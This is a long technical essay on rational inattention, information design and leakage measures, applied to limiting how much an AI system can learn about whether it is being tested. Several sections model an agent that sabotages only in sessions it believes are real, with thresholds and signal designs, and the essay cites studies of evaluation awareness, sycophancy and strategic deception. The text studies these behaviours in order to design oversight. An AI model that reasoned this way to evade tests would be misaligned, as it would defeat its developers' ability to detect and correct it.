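The general version of the theory allows information to have any cost, while a specific version assumes the cost is proportional to mutual information. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) develops a test of the general version. The test requires data on how often a person takes each action in each state, and it checks two conditions.

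One condition is that a person uses information well. Across all the occasions on which they chose a particular action, no other single action should have paid better, given how often each state occurred on those occasions. The other condition is that they choose well what to learn. If a person faced several problems, no set of swaps between what they learned in one and what they learned in another should raise the total payoff. A person who looked carefully for a small prize and carelessly for a large one would fail this condition, because exchanging the two would have earned more. If a person's choices meet both conditions, some cost of information explains them.

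Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, ran experiments with students in New York. The students saw a screen with 100 balls, some red and some blue, and chose an action whose payoff depended on the number of red balls. They had no time limit, so anyone could get the right answer by counting, but very few did. In the experiments that varied the size of the reward, the students earned points that raised their chance of winning a cash prize.

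Dean and Neligh tested the effect of adding an option in an experiment. The screen showed either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. A safe option paid 50 points. A second option paid 30 or 40 points if there were 49 red balls, and 52 or 55 if there were 51, depending on the group. With little to gain from looking closely, the 28 students chose the second option in only 28.3% of the rounds with 51 red balls. When a third option was added that paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51, that share rose to 55.6%.

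People whose information stayed the same could not have done this, because for them a new option can only draw choices away from the old ones, not make any of them more popular. The result is good evidence that people adjust what they learn to what is at stake, although only 39% of the students individually showed a clear effect.

Another experiment kept two equally likely states and varied the reward for a correct guess. Accuracy among 52 students rose from 67% at 5 points to 75% at 95 points. In this simple design, Caplin and Dean's conditions require only that people do better than chance and do not become less accurate as the reward rises. Eighty-one percent of the students showed no significant violation of either condition. This supports the general theory, but the test is not very demanding, as Dean and Neligh acknowledge.

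### A fixed price and a fixed cap both fail

The specific version fits the results of the same experiment much less well. If λ is constant, accuracy at one reward determines accuracy at every other. An accuracy of 67% at 5 points implies a λ of about 7 points per nat. With that λ, students playing for 95 points should make less than one mistake in half a million guesses. They made one in four, which implies a λ of about 86 points per nat.

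Averaging over people with different prices could exaggerate this gap, but Dean and Neligh also compared each student's accuracy at different rewards. Accuracy rose significantly less than expected under a constant price in 66 of 221 comparisons, and significantly more in only 8.

*Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice* examines how people choose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. As expected, their choices became less random as the amounts grew.

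A fixed cap errs the other way, since it predicts no response to the reward at all. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) turns this prediction into a general test. A person whose limits are the same in every problem can learn the same things for a small prize as for a large one, and should do so, because the model puts no penalty on learning within the cap. If problems differ only in the reward for a correct answer, accuracy must therefore be the same in all of them.

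Caplin and colleagues applied the test to data from earlier experiments:

| Task | Does accuracy fit a fixed cap? |
|---|---|
| Judging whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls are red | No |
| Judging whether three or four of seven equations are correct | Not rejected |
| Judging whether 7-sided or 9-sided shapes are more common | No, at any of four difficulty levels |
| Counting between 38 and 42 dots | No |
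| Judging an angle between 35 and 55 degrees | Not rejected |

The dots and angles tasks are the most useful to compare, because the same 81 people did both for rewards between 1 and 100 points. When playing for the smallest rewards, people would have earned about 50% more on the dots task if they had been as attentive as they were for the largest, but they would have gained nothing on the angles task. People can count dots more carefully, but looking at an angle for longer does not help much. The equations task is less informative, because people already got more than 80% of the equations right for the smallest reward and had little room to improve.

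A fixed cap therefore seems to describe people best where extra effort is useless. Caplin and colleagues also mention a machine-learning system that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. Its predictions satisfy both of Caplin and Dean's conditions but fail the test for a fixed cap, as people's choices do in most of these tasks.

Dean and Neligh also tested the effect of the prior. They told 54 students that one answer had a probability of 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%, and paid $10 for a correct guess. The specific theory predicts that people will stop looking once the prior makes them surer than looking normally would, like the agent above that always answers "yes" at 90%. About 30% of the students who should have stopped looking always gave the likelier answer, compared with 0% to 13% of those who should have kept looking. Students therefore responded to the prior in the predicted direction, but most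 did not stop looking when they should have.

### The objection from perception

Mutual information does not depend on any order or distance between states. If every action has the same payoff in two states, the formula gives the same choice probabilities in both, however different they look. Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, argue that this leads to false predictions about perception.

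In a standard experiment, a person watches a field of moving dots and says whether they are drifting mainly left or mainly right. Sometimes nearly all the dots move the same way, and sometimes the drift is barely visible, but the reward for a correct answer is always the same. With λ at 0.48 and a reward of 1, the formula therefore predicts that the person will be correct 89% of the time, however visible the drift is. As the drift changes from left to right, the chance of answering "right" should jump from 11% to 89% at the point where the direction changes and be flat on either side. Real responses follow a smooth S-shaped curve, with many errors near the midpoint and few at the extremes.

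Dean and Neligh found the same with coloured balls. They paid 23 students to say whether the number of red balls was above or below 50. The number of possible values varied from 8 to 20. The students made more mistakes when the number of red balls was close to 50.

Hébert and Woodford add that the problem also occurs with written numbers. People who have to say quickly whether a two-digit number is larger or smaller than 65 are slower and less accurate when the number is close to 65, even though the digits are legible.

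Their alternative sorts the states into overlapping neighbourhoods of similar states. The more neighbourhoods two states share, the harder they are to tell apart, so 50 red balls are harder to distinguish from 51 than from 60. If every state belongs to a single neighbourhood, mutual information is one of the information costs the theory allows. With suitable neighbourhoods, the predicted responses follow the S-shaped curve.

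The choice of information cost can also determine whether a model makes a definite prediction. Suppose investors profit from selling a currency only if enough others sell too. When information costs are proportional to mutual information, such a model can have many equilibria, so knowing the state of the economy is not enough to predict whether the currency will collapse. The neighbourhood-based costs lead to a single equilibrium.

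Neighbourhoods do not explain why people respond less to rewards than mutual information predicts, so Dean and Neligh replace Shannon's entropy with a more general measure that has an adjustable parameter. Setting the parameter to 1 gives Shannon's entropy, and Hébert and Woodford report that a value of about 13 fits the experiments best. Raising the mutual information to a power also helps. The best models in Dean and Neligh's comparison combine one of these changes with neighbourhoods. *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (2026) starts from the same finding and fits another family of costs to the same experiment, but lets the overall level of cost differ from person to person.

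Only some of the theory's predictions depend on the specific cost function. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that random mistakes appear in any model with noisy information, and that in most models with costly information, people respond more when the stakes are higher. The exact logit formula requires that the agent can choose any information it likes and that the cost is based on mutual information. Without knowing the right cost function, someone who knows an agent's payoffs and prior can still often predict which way its behaviour will move when the stakes change, but not how often it will take each action.

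## Where the analogy fails: the agent no longer chooses its information

Every prediction in the last section is about an agent that decides what to find out. Under an information budget, the designer decides, often because the agent's goals may conflict with the designer's. Maćkowiak and colleagues place such cases outside the theory of rational inattention (RI). In the 2021 version of their review, they describe many established models as based on "imperfect information of an exogenously given form; this is not RI".

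An agent that chooses its own information can behave differently from one that is given it, although at even odds the two sometimes behave the same. Take the yes/no question from the last section, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, and compare three agents. One loses 0.48 units of reward per nat of information it acquires (λ = 0.48), one can choose any information up to half a bit, and one receives the signal that is wrong 11% of the time. At even odds, all three are right 89% of the time, so their answers don't distinguish them. Their behavior differs once the odds change. The table shows how often each agent is wrong when the correct answer is "no".

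| Chance that the answer is "yes" | Pays for information | Chooses within a half-bit cap | Receives the 11% signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 75% | 36% | 18% | 11% |
| 90% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The agent that pays for information keeps the same posteriors as the prior changes, until it stops acquiring information. With an imposed signal, as Matějka and McKay point out, a change in the prior changes the posteriors directly. When the prior probability of "yes" is 75%, the third agent is 96% sure of "yes" after a "yes" reading but only 73% sure of "no" after a "no" reading. When the prior is 90%, "yes" is still slightly more likely after a "no" reading, so the agent ignores the signal.

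Most of the other regularities also depend on the agent choosing its information. Random mistakes are an exception, because any agent with noisy information makes them. An agent with a fixed signal does not respond more strongly to higher stakes. If every payoff doubles, its ranking of the actions after each signal stays the same, and so does its behavior. It also cannot turn its attention to whatever is most uncertain, as rationally inattentive agents do.

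### An improvement that makes an option less popular

Matějka and McKay's theorem that raising an option's payoff never makes it less popular does not extend to imposed information. Their counterexample, given in a footnote, has two equally likely states and two actions:

| | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | −2 | 4 |
| Action 2 | 0 | x |

The agent cannot see the state, only a reading of action 2's payoff with a random error that is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1.

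Suppose first that x is −2. The reading falls between −1 and 1 in state 1 and between −3 and −1 in state 2. These ranges do not overlap, so the agent can infer the state from the reading. It takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2, and earns 2 on average.

When x rises to 0, action 2 becomes better in state 2 and is no worse in state 1. But its payoff is now 0 in both states, so the reading is the same in both and carries no information. Action 1 is worth 1 on average and action 2 is worth 0, so the agent always takes action 1. The improvement reduces the share of action 2 from a half to zero and halves the agent's average payoff.

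The same calculation works for other values of x. When x is −1, the two ranges half overlap, so the reading reveals the state half the time and is useless otherwise. The last column is for an agent that faces the same payoffs but chooses its own information, losing 1 unit of payoff per nat.

| x | Bits in the reading | Share of action 2 with this reading | Share of action 2 with chosen information |
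|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 50% | 42.3% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 25% | 42.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 43.1% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 44.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The share of action 2 rises steadily when the agent chooses its information, as the theorem requires, but falls to zero and then recovers when the reading is imposed.

The example has a limit that matters for safety, because it holds fixed an instrument that measures a payoff. Matějka and McKay define the state as the list of payoffs, so a change in x also changes what the agent can learn. If a designer instead fixes how likely each signal is in each state, regardless of the payoffs, the posterior after each signal stays the same. A higher payoff for action 2 can then only make that action more attractive, so the improvement cannot backfire as it does in the example.

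The counterexample therefore applies to systems that learn about their situation from the results of their actions, such as test scores, error messages or account balances. Suppose a trading agent can tell a simulated market from the real one only because one kind of trade loses money in the simulation. If the developers correct this, the trade becomes more attractive, but the agent can no longer tell which market it is in. All its decisions may change, including how often it makes that trade.

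### What a prediction needs

We need to know an agent's payoffs, its prior and the information structure to predict its behaviour when somebody else supplies its information. In rational inattention, the information structure follows from the payoffs, the prior and the price of information. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* notes that an economist can calculate the choice probabilities directly, without working out the information structure.

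A safety designer is in nearly the opposite position. The designer has some control over the information structure but is unsure of the agent's payoffs, and the prior is whatever the agent learned in training. A budget of κ bits does not determine the information structure, because many different signals carry the same number of bits.

The missing payoffs can change how often the agent sabotages, even when the budget, the signal and the prior stay the same. Suppose half of all sessions are tests, and an agent receives the 11% signal about which kind of session it is in. The agent gains 1 by sabotaging in real use and loses L by sabotaging in a test, where the developers catch it. If L is less than about 1/8, the agent sabotages every session, whatever the signal. If L is between about 1/8 and 8, it sabotages only when the signal points to real use, which is half of all sessions. If L is more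 than about 8, it never sabotages.

The agent's prior also matters, and it need not match the true frequency of tests. Let L be 2, so that the agent sabotages only when it is more than two-thirds sure of being in real use. If it knows that sessions are tests half the time, it sabotages in half of all sessions. If training has left it expecting a test nine times out of ten, a signal that points to real use makes it only 47% sure, so it never sabotages. An operator who saw no sabotage could wrongly conclude that the agent had good intentions, when it would start sabotaging if it learned how often tests really occur.

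### Unknown and mistaken models of the world

Perhaps a designer could recover the missing inputs by watching the system for long enough. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer could learn this way, under assumptions that favour the observer. The agent maximises its expected utility, which the observer can measure. The observer also knows how every decision turns out in the training environment, and the agent predicts those outcomes correctly. The only unknown is the agent's world model, meaning its picture of the causes behind the outcomes.

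Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. The developers then consider using it for patients who take another drug, one that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything the observer could see in training and disagree about the new patients:

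| | Success rate in training | New patients, world model 1 | New patients, world model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An agent with world model 1 would give the new patients treatment 1, and an agent with world model 2 would give them treatment 0. No amount of data from training can show which model the agent has.

An observer can sometimes rule out at least one decision in a new situation, and Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when this is possible. Roughly, the observer has a better chance if the new situation was already common in training.

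A further theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment has changed but not how. An observer can never rule out any decision by such an agent, whatever it did before. This is a problem for an information budget, because a system that realises it has left training, and from whom the designer withholds the details, is in much the same position. Giving the agent data from the new environment can make it more predictable, since the data narrow down which world models it might have, but this may not be enough. Bellot and colleagues imagine moving the medical AI from young patients, 40% of whom have high blood pressure, to older ones, 90% of whom do, and the bound they derive still excludes neither treatment.

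All of this assumes that the observer can measure what the agent wants. If the agent has developed a goal of its own, and nobody knows how that goal relates to the measured one, its behaviour in training places no limit on what it will prefer in a new situation. Some limit returns if the observer can assume that the two goals are closely related, for example that in at least 90% of the cases where the patient is well by the developers' measure, the patient is also well by the agent's own standard. These results apply only to behavioural evidence, so they would not bind someone who could read the agent's world model from its internals.

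The agents in these theorems at least predict their training environment correctly. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that cannot represent the truth. Such an agent adopts whichever of its possible world models best fits the data its own actions have produced. It then does whatever is best according to that model, which produces more data. Some actions can persist because they produce the evidence that makes them look best.

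One of their examples is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Agreeing brings approval, and an assistant whose world models do not distinguish approval from accuracy takes that approval as evidence that it was right. Depending on the rewards, its behaviour either settles into flattery or keeps switching back and forth. In their model of strategic deception, even a heavier penalty may not help, since the agent can go on underestimating the risk.

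Xu and colleagues also ran experiments on six families of language models, and found that the models behaved safely only within limited ranges of the rewards. The models included GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now well behind the best systems. The experiments also cannot establish that the models hold the kind of beliefs the theory describes, because other mechanisms could produce the same choices.

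The theoretical point does not depend on the experiments. The rational inattention formula uses the true frequency of each state and assumes that the agent knows it. But an agent can reason correctly and still hold a wrong belief indefinitely, and a cap on the number of bits it receives does not determine which wrong belief it will form from them.

### A ceiling on harm

One result from rational inattention does carry over, and it requires no knowledge of the agent's goals or beliefs.

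Let h(a,s) be the score of action a in situation s on a scale for some particular harm, and let p(s) be the actual frequency of each situation. Let V(κ) be the highest average score that any rule P(a|s) for choosing actions can achieve, subject to I(S;A) ≤ κ. This is Sims's problem with the harm score in place of the agent's own payoff, so the choice formula from the last section solves it.

Suppose that S can affect the agent's actions only through the context, and that the context carries at most κ bits about S. Then the agent's average score cannot exceed V(κ).

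To prove this, note that the agent's behaviour, whatever the reasons for it, amounts to some rule P(a|s). By the data-processing inequality,

I(S;A) ≤ I(S;C) ≤ κ.

The agent's rule is therefore one of the rules that satisfy the constraint, and V(κ) is the highest score among all of them.

If the weights supply further information about S, the same argument works with I(S;C) + I(S;W|C) in place of I(S;C). The frequencies p(s) describe how people use the system, so a designer may be able to measure them, and they need not match what the agent believes.

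In the example of the reviewers who skip one file in 100, the agent scores 1 if it slips an error into the skipped file and 0 otherwise. If the agent gets a tenth of a bit about the reviewers' choice, V(κ) is about 6.5%, the same figure that the inequality in *Do-Divergence* gave. That inequality is therefore as tight as possible in this case, because some signal carrying a tenth of a bit allows a success rate of about 6.5%.

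The kind of signal matters for the saboteur described earlier, which gains 1 in real use and loses 2 in a test, with the two equally likely. Here, the harm score is the saboteur's payoff.

| Information about the session | Best average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Reveals the truth half the time, otherwise blank (half a bit) | 0.25 |
| Wrong 11% of the time (half a bit) | 0.34 |
| Best possible signal with half a bit | 0.36 |
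| Full information | 0.50 |

The ceiling for half a bit is 0.36, which an agent reaches only with a signal that prompts sabotage in 40% of sessions and is right about 97% of those. The other two half-bit signals fall short because nobody designed them with sabotage in mind. The designer's worst case is therefore a rationally inattentive agent that wants to cause this harm, since it would pick the most useful half bit available.

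The ceiling does not predict what an agent will do. An agent with no interest in sabotage scores 0. An agent that sabotages everything ruins every real session, but it scores −0.5, far below the ceiling, because the scale subtracts 2 for each test in which the developers catch it.

A designer who cares only about real sessions should leave tests out of the score. If the score is 1 for each real session that the agent sabotages and 0 for everything else, V(κ) is 0.5 even when κ is zero, because the agent can sabotage every real session without knowing which ones are real. The ceiling helps only with harms that are hard to cause without information, and only if the designer has included those harms in the score.

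### Information design

Economists also study the case in which one party decides what another will learn, which they call information design. Its mathematics overlaps with that of rational inattention. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that in both theories a single joint distribution of states and actions can describe both what the agent learns and what it does. In information design, however, a sender chooses the signal to make a receiver act in the sender's interest.

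In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show what a sender can achieve when the receiver knows how the signal works and reasons correctly. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and chooses which investigation to carry out. The judge convicts if the defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty, and 30% of defendants are guilty. With no investigation, the judge convicts nobody. With an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent, the judge convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that half of those convicted are innocent.

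A safety designer can use the same method. Suppose only 10% of sessions are tests, and the saboteur still gains 1 in real use and loses 2 in a test. With no signal, it is 90% sure of being in real use, so it sabotages every session. The designer could send a warning in every test and in two-ninths of real sessions. After a warning, the chance of real use is two-thirds, which makes the saboteur indifferent. Sending slightly fewer warnings in real sessions would give it a reason to hold back when warned. It would then sabotage about 78% of real sessions instead of all of them.

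That is the lowest share any signal can produce, and the signal carries about 0.19 bits. Information design is a closer model of the safety problem than rational inattention, because the number of bits follows from what the designer wants the agent to do.

The method depends on knowing the agent's payoffs. If the agent loses 1.5 from a failed sabotage instead of 2, it acts whenever it is more than 60% sure of being in real use. It is still above that threshold after the warning, so it sabotages every session. The designer must also be right about the agent's prior and be sure that the agent has no other source of information about the session.

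Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, also use the theory to handle that last kind of uncertainty. An analyst can ask which patterns of behaviour are possible across all signals, rather than which signal is best. The saboteur holds back only when real use is at most twice as likely as a test. Since tests make up 10% of sessions, the real sessions in which it holds back can make up at most 20% of all sessions. Real sessions make up 90%, so it sabotages at least seven-ninths of them, or 78%, whatever else it learns.

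To use this prediction, a designer must know the agent's payoffs, but not what information it has. The ceiling V(κ) holds without knowledge of the payoffs, as long as there is a limit on the agent's information. A designer who is unsure of both the payoffs and the limit cannot use either result.

### Claims that language models are rationally inattentive

Some researchers argue, based on both the internal workings and the behavior of language models, that the models act like the agents in Sims's theory. If they are right, the economists' formulas might apply to language models after all.

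The internal argument concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each earlier piece of text should affect the next one. For each piece i, the model calculates a relevance score sᵢ, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight on i = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ),

where τ is a constant that depends on the size of the network. Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, point out that this has the same form as the rational inattention formula, with scores in place of payoffs and τ in place of λ. They prove that the weights maximise the average score plus τ times the entropy of the weights, and they regard this as a rational inattention problem.

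Nguyen and Zhu's maximisation resembles the rational inattention problem, but it has no uncertain state and no prior, and therefore no mutual information. It rewards spreading the weights out, whereas rational inattention penalises an agent for making its actions depend on the state. If one option is certainly worth 1 and another is certainly worth 0, a rationally inattentive agent has nothing to learn and always takes the better option, but the attention formula with τ = 0.48 puts only 89% of the weight on it. The network also has to compare all the pieces of text before it can assign any weights, so it has already processed the information it is supposed to economise on.

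Formulas of this shape turn up in many places, including some where no one chooses what to learn. For example, Matějka and McKay mention derivations from statistical physics and from a model of an agent trying to steady a trembling hand.

The behavioural argument uses the two conditions from Caplin and Dean's test, which check whether an agent uses its information well and whether it chooses well what to learn. *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (2021) applies a version of the test to image classifiers. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) extend the test to language models in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models* and conclude that the models act as rationally inattentive agents.

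Jain and Krishnamurthy's version of the test treats the model's payoffs as unknown and checks whether any payoffs and information costs would satisfy both conditions. This is very easy to pass, because both conditions hold for any behaviour if every payoff is zero and every cost is the same. They acknowledge that trivial payoffs can pass, so they look for the payoffs that satisfy the conditions by the widest margin.

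In Jain and Krishnamurthy's example, a system built on the language model LLaMA sorts texts into six levels of hate speech, and they use 200 of its classifications. By their formula, a test with six levels and the minimum of two environments has 74 numbers to adjust and only 62 inequalities to satisfy. The payoffs they recover are highest for correct classifications, especially of the most hateful texts. These payoffs summarize the classifier's behavior reasonably well, but they do not show that it chose what to learn. Jain and Krishnamurthy note that the analyst supplies the texts and that the model has no control over them.

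The chest X-ray experiment from the last section, reported in *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2025), is a much stronger test. The researchers set the system's payoffs themselves, so they did not have to guess them. In training, a network adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad its predictions are. Caplin and colleagues trained the same network 400 times with each of three losses, and varied how much a mistake counted on an X-ray labeled as pneumonia. Only 1.3% of the X-rays had that label.

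The network made the best predictions available given its information and its loss, but it did not always learn the most useful things it could. The networks trained with less weight on pneumonia did better under every loss Caplin and colleagues used to judge the predictions. That should not happen if a network can choose freely from a fixed set of ways to learn, because the other networks could then have learned whatever the better ones did. The results do fit a learner for which some kinds of information are more costly than others, though these costs may not correspond to any real expense, such as computing time.

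Caplin and colleagues claim only that the network behaves as if it had such costs. They tested the general theory and left the version based on mutual information to later work. Their result also concerns training, which involves something like a choice of information because it determines which features of an X-ray the network will respond to. Training selects features that suit a loss the developers know, and developers can shape the selection further by adding a penalty on information. After training, the network's way of reading an X-ray is fixed. An information budget applies to an already trained system, whose goals may differ from the loss that produced it.

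Other researchers try to measure language models' preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that six tests of properties such as consistency among a model's choices broadly support the idea of stable preferences. It also shows that fine-tuning can give an open model a chosen level of risk tolerance. If methods like these worked for every kind of decision, they would supply the payoffs that a designer lacks.

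*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that results of this kind change with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices, so it recommends using them to diagnose a particular system and not as evidence that the system has a stable utility function. Safety designers also most need the payoffs for acts like sabotage when nobody is watching, and these are hard to measure because a system that would commit sabotage only when unobserved has a reason to choose differently in a test. Developers would first have to keep the system from knowing that it was being tested, which is the problem the information budget was supposed to solve.

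## Specifying the budget: which fact, which distribution, which measure

A designer who writes I(S;C) ≤ 0.1 has to decide what S stands for, what C includes, which probabilities go into the calculation, and whether mutual information is the right thing to limit. A poor choice on any of these can let the system do what the designer feared while staying within the budget.

### Choosing the fact

A natural choice for S is whether a session is a test or real use, because a system that can tell the difference could behave well only in tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's output so often stated that it was being tested.

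*EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which nine frontier models tried to tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing earns 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. If tests and real use are equally likely, a score of 0.83 requires at least 0.13 bits of information about S, and 0.95 requires at least 0.37. To meet a budget of 0.1 bit, a designer would have to make contexts less revealing than those transcripts.

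The system might also act on a different fact, such as whether anyone will read the logs. If developers read the logs of half the tests and half the real sessions, a context can reveal whether its session's logs will be read and still carry zero bits about whether the session is a test. An S that records both facts would cover this. By the data-processing inequality, a limit on information about a detailed fact also limits information about anything that depends on the context only through that fact. But too much detail makes the work impossible. If S includes which program the client wants repaired, an assistant allowed only 0.1 bit about S cannot repair it.

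### Limiting the context or the actions

A limit on I(S;C) restricts what the system can learn about S while it runs, but not what is already in its weights. A limit on I(S;A) lets the system read anything and restricts how far its behaviour depends on S. If I(S;A) is zero, the system acts the same way in tests as in real use, so tests show how it will behave. A system that sabotages every session also meets this limit, but tests would expose the sabotage.

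Tests and real sessions often contain different tasks, so a system that does each task properly will act differently in the two. The designer therefore has to compare sessions with the same task, which means limiting I(S;A|T), where T is the task. A has to cover everything the system does, including the notes it saves and the files it changes.

An information limit slightly above zero still permits a lot of harm. Suppose tests and real sessions are equally common, and an agent never sabotages a test but sabotages 1% of real sessions. Its actions carry 0.005 bits of information about S. With a limit of 0.1 bit, it could sabotage 18% of real sessions and still pass every test. Applying the same limit to the context would not prevent this, because 18% of real sessions could have contexts that identify them as real while the rest look like tests.

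### Two signals with the same budget

Suppose half of all sessions are tests and the budget is 0.1 bit. A noisy signal that is wrong 31.6% of the time uses the whole budget, and so does an occasional signal that reveals the truth in 10% of sessions and is otherwise blank.

The noisy signal never makes an agent more than about 68% sure of its situation, while the occasional signal sometimes makes it certain. The two half-bit signals in the first section differed in the same way. An agent that sabotages only when it is more than 90% sure of being in real use never does so with the noisy signal, but with the occasional signal it sabotages 10% of real sessions and no tests.

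The noisy signal is worse for an agent that needs to be only 60% sure. This agent sabotages 68% of real sessions with the noisy signal and 10% with the occasional one. But with the noisy signal it also sabotages 32% of tests, so developers have a good chance of catching it.

The budget allows a worse signal than either of these for the more cautious agent. A signal that carries only 0.1 bit could be designed so that in about 16% of all sessions, including 29% of the real ones, it makes an agent 90% sure of being in real use.

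*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that an average measure such as mutual information suits an engineer who uses a channel many times, but not a designer worried about someone who sees a single output. The designer's concern applies to an AI system that needs only one good opportunity to cause harm.

### Choosing the distribution

The noisy signal carries 0.1 bit if half of sessions are tests, but only about 0.004 bits if 1% are. It is equally accurate in both cases, but there is less uncertainty to remove when tests are rare.

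At those odds, the entropy of S is only 0.08 bits, so a budget of 0.1 bit would allow the designer to tell the system outright whether each session is a test. If the designer measured the budget on equal numbers of tests and real sessions, then applied it where tests are rare, it would barely restrict what the system could be told about S.

An agent that knows tests are this rare also starts out 99% sure of being in real use. If it sabotages whenever it is more than 90% sure, it needs no signal. The designer would do better to run more tests than to tighten the budget.

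Rare values cause a similar problem when S has many possible values. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010) shows that the mutual information can approach zero as one value becomes rarer, however clearly the output reveals that value. For example, if one company accounts for one session in 10,000, a context that always reveals whether the client is that company carries about 0.0015 bits.

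A designer can avoid choosing a distribution by limiting the channel's capacity, which is the highest mutual information it can have under any prior. But the noisy and occasional signals both have a capacity of 0.1 bit, so this limit does not distinguish them either.

### Measuring how much a signal helps a guesser

Some researchers measure leakage by how much a signal improves a single guess. Without a signal, an agent at even odds guesses S correctly half the time. The noisy signal raises this to 68.4%, and the occasional signal to 55%. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the chance of guessing correctly with the signal divided by the chance without it. This is log₂(0.684/0.5) ≈ 0.45 bits for the noisy signal and log₂(0.55/0.5) ≈ 0.14 bits for the occasional one.

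Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, allow for a designer who does not know which fact the guesser wants. Their measure, maximal leakage, is the largest such improvement for any fact connected to the signal only through S. It has a simple formula:

maximal leakage = log₂ Σ_y max_s P(y|s),

where y runs over the possible readings. For the noisy signal the sum is 0.684 + 0.684, and for the occasional signal it is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9, so the results are again 0.45 and 0.14 bits. Maximal leakage depends on which values of S are possible but not on how likely they are, so the designer does not need to know how common tests are.

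The occasional signal looks much safer by this measure, although it is the only one of the two that affects the agent with the 90% threshold. Issa and colleagues state the underlying assumption that the designer accepts a signal that reveals everything, provided it does so rarely.

Maximal leakage works better for long secrets. In the earlier example of a safe with a 50-bit combination, one signal revealed the first bit and another revealed the whole combination in one session out of 50. Each carried about one bit of mutual information, but the maximal leakage is 1 bit for the first signal and about 44 bits for the second.

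In *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022) score each reading separately, using the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any value. Both readings of the noisy signal score 0.45 bits. The occasional signal scores zero when blank and one bit when it reveals the truth, so a limit of half a bit on every reading would exclude it. This measure again depends on the prior. If 99% of sessions are real, a reading that makes the agent certain of real use scores only 0.014 bits.

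### Limiting the agent's confidence

Differential privacy, a standard from database research, limits how much any output can depend on one person's record. Applied to S, it requires that no reading be more than e^ε times as likely under one value of S as under another. For the noisy signal, the largest ratio is 0.684/0.316, or about 2.2. For the occasional signal, the ratio is unbounded because a reading that reveals a test never occurs in real use.

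By Bayes' rule, a reading multiplies the agent's odds by this ratio. If the ratio is at most r and the agent starts with probability p, its posterior is therefore at most

p / (p + (1 − p)/r).

Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, prove that differential privacy is equivalent to a limit of this kind and a matching lower limit, for every prior. In their example, employees say whether they feel supported by their manager, who sees only a noisy count of the answers. If ε is 0.1 and the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular employee said no, seeing the count can only move that estimate to between 48% and 52%.

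| Measure | Noisy signal | Occasional signal | Does a limit on it cap the posterior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information at even odds | 0.10 bits | 0.10 bits | No |
| Mutual information if 1% of sessions are tests | 0.004 bits | 0.008 bits | No |
| Maximal leakage | 0.45 bits | 0.14 bits | No |
| Largest likelihood ratio | 2.2 | Unbounded | Yes |

To keep an agent that starts at even odds from becoming more than 90% sure, a designer can allow a likelihood ratio of up to 9. A signal that is wrong 10% of the time meets this limit, even though it carries 0.53 bits, more than five times the budget. If the agent starts out 80% sure, the ratio can be at most 2.25. If it starts out 95% sure, no limit on the signal will keep it below 90%.

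Alvim and colleagues prove that limiting the ratio also limits mutual information, but that limiting mutual information does not limit the ratio. A limit on the ratio can be too strict. Suppose a log entry rules out one of a thousand clients, chosen at random from the 999 who are not the real one. The entry carries only about 0.0014 bits about who the real client is, but the ratio is unbounded because the entry could never have ruled out the real client. Saeidian and colleagues give a similar example and call the result overly pessimistic.

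The strict standard is hard to meet with text, because a single phrase that appears only in tests makes the ratio unbounded. The designer could lower the ratio by adding the phrase to some real sessions. If it appears in 20% of tests and 10% of real sessions, the ratio falls to 2.

A common relaxation adds a small allowance, δ, to the limit. The probability of any set of readings under one value of S can then be at most e^ε times its probability under another value, plus δ. The occasional signal satisfies this relaxed version with ε at zero and δ at 0.1, because each of its revealing readings has a probability of at most 0.1. A designer who wants to rule out certainty therefore needs the strict version. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (2016) shows that the relaxed version is equivalent to a form of mutual-information limit.

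### Adding up over tasks

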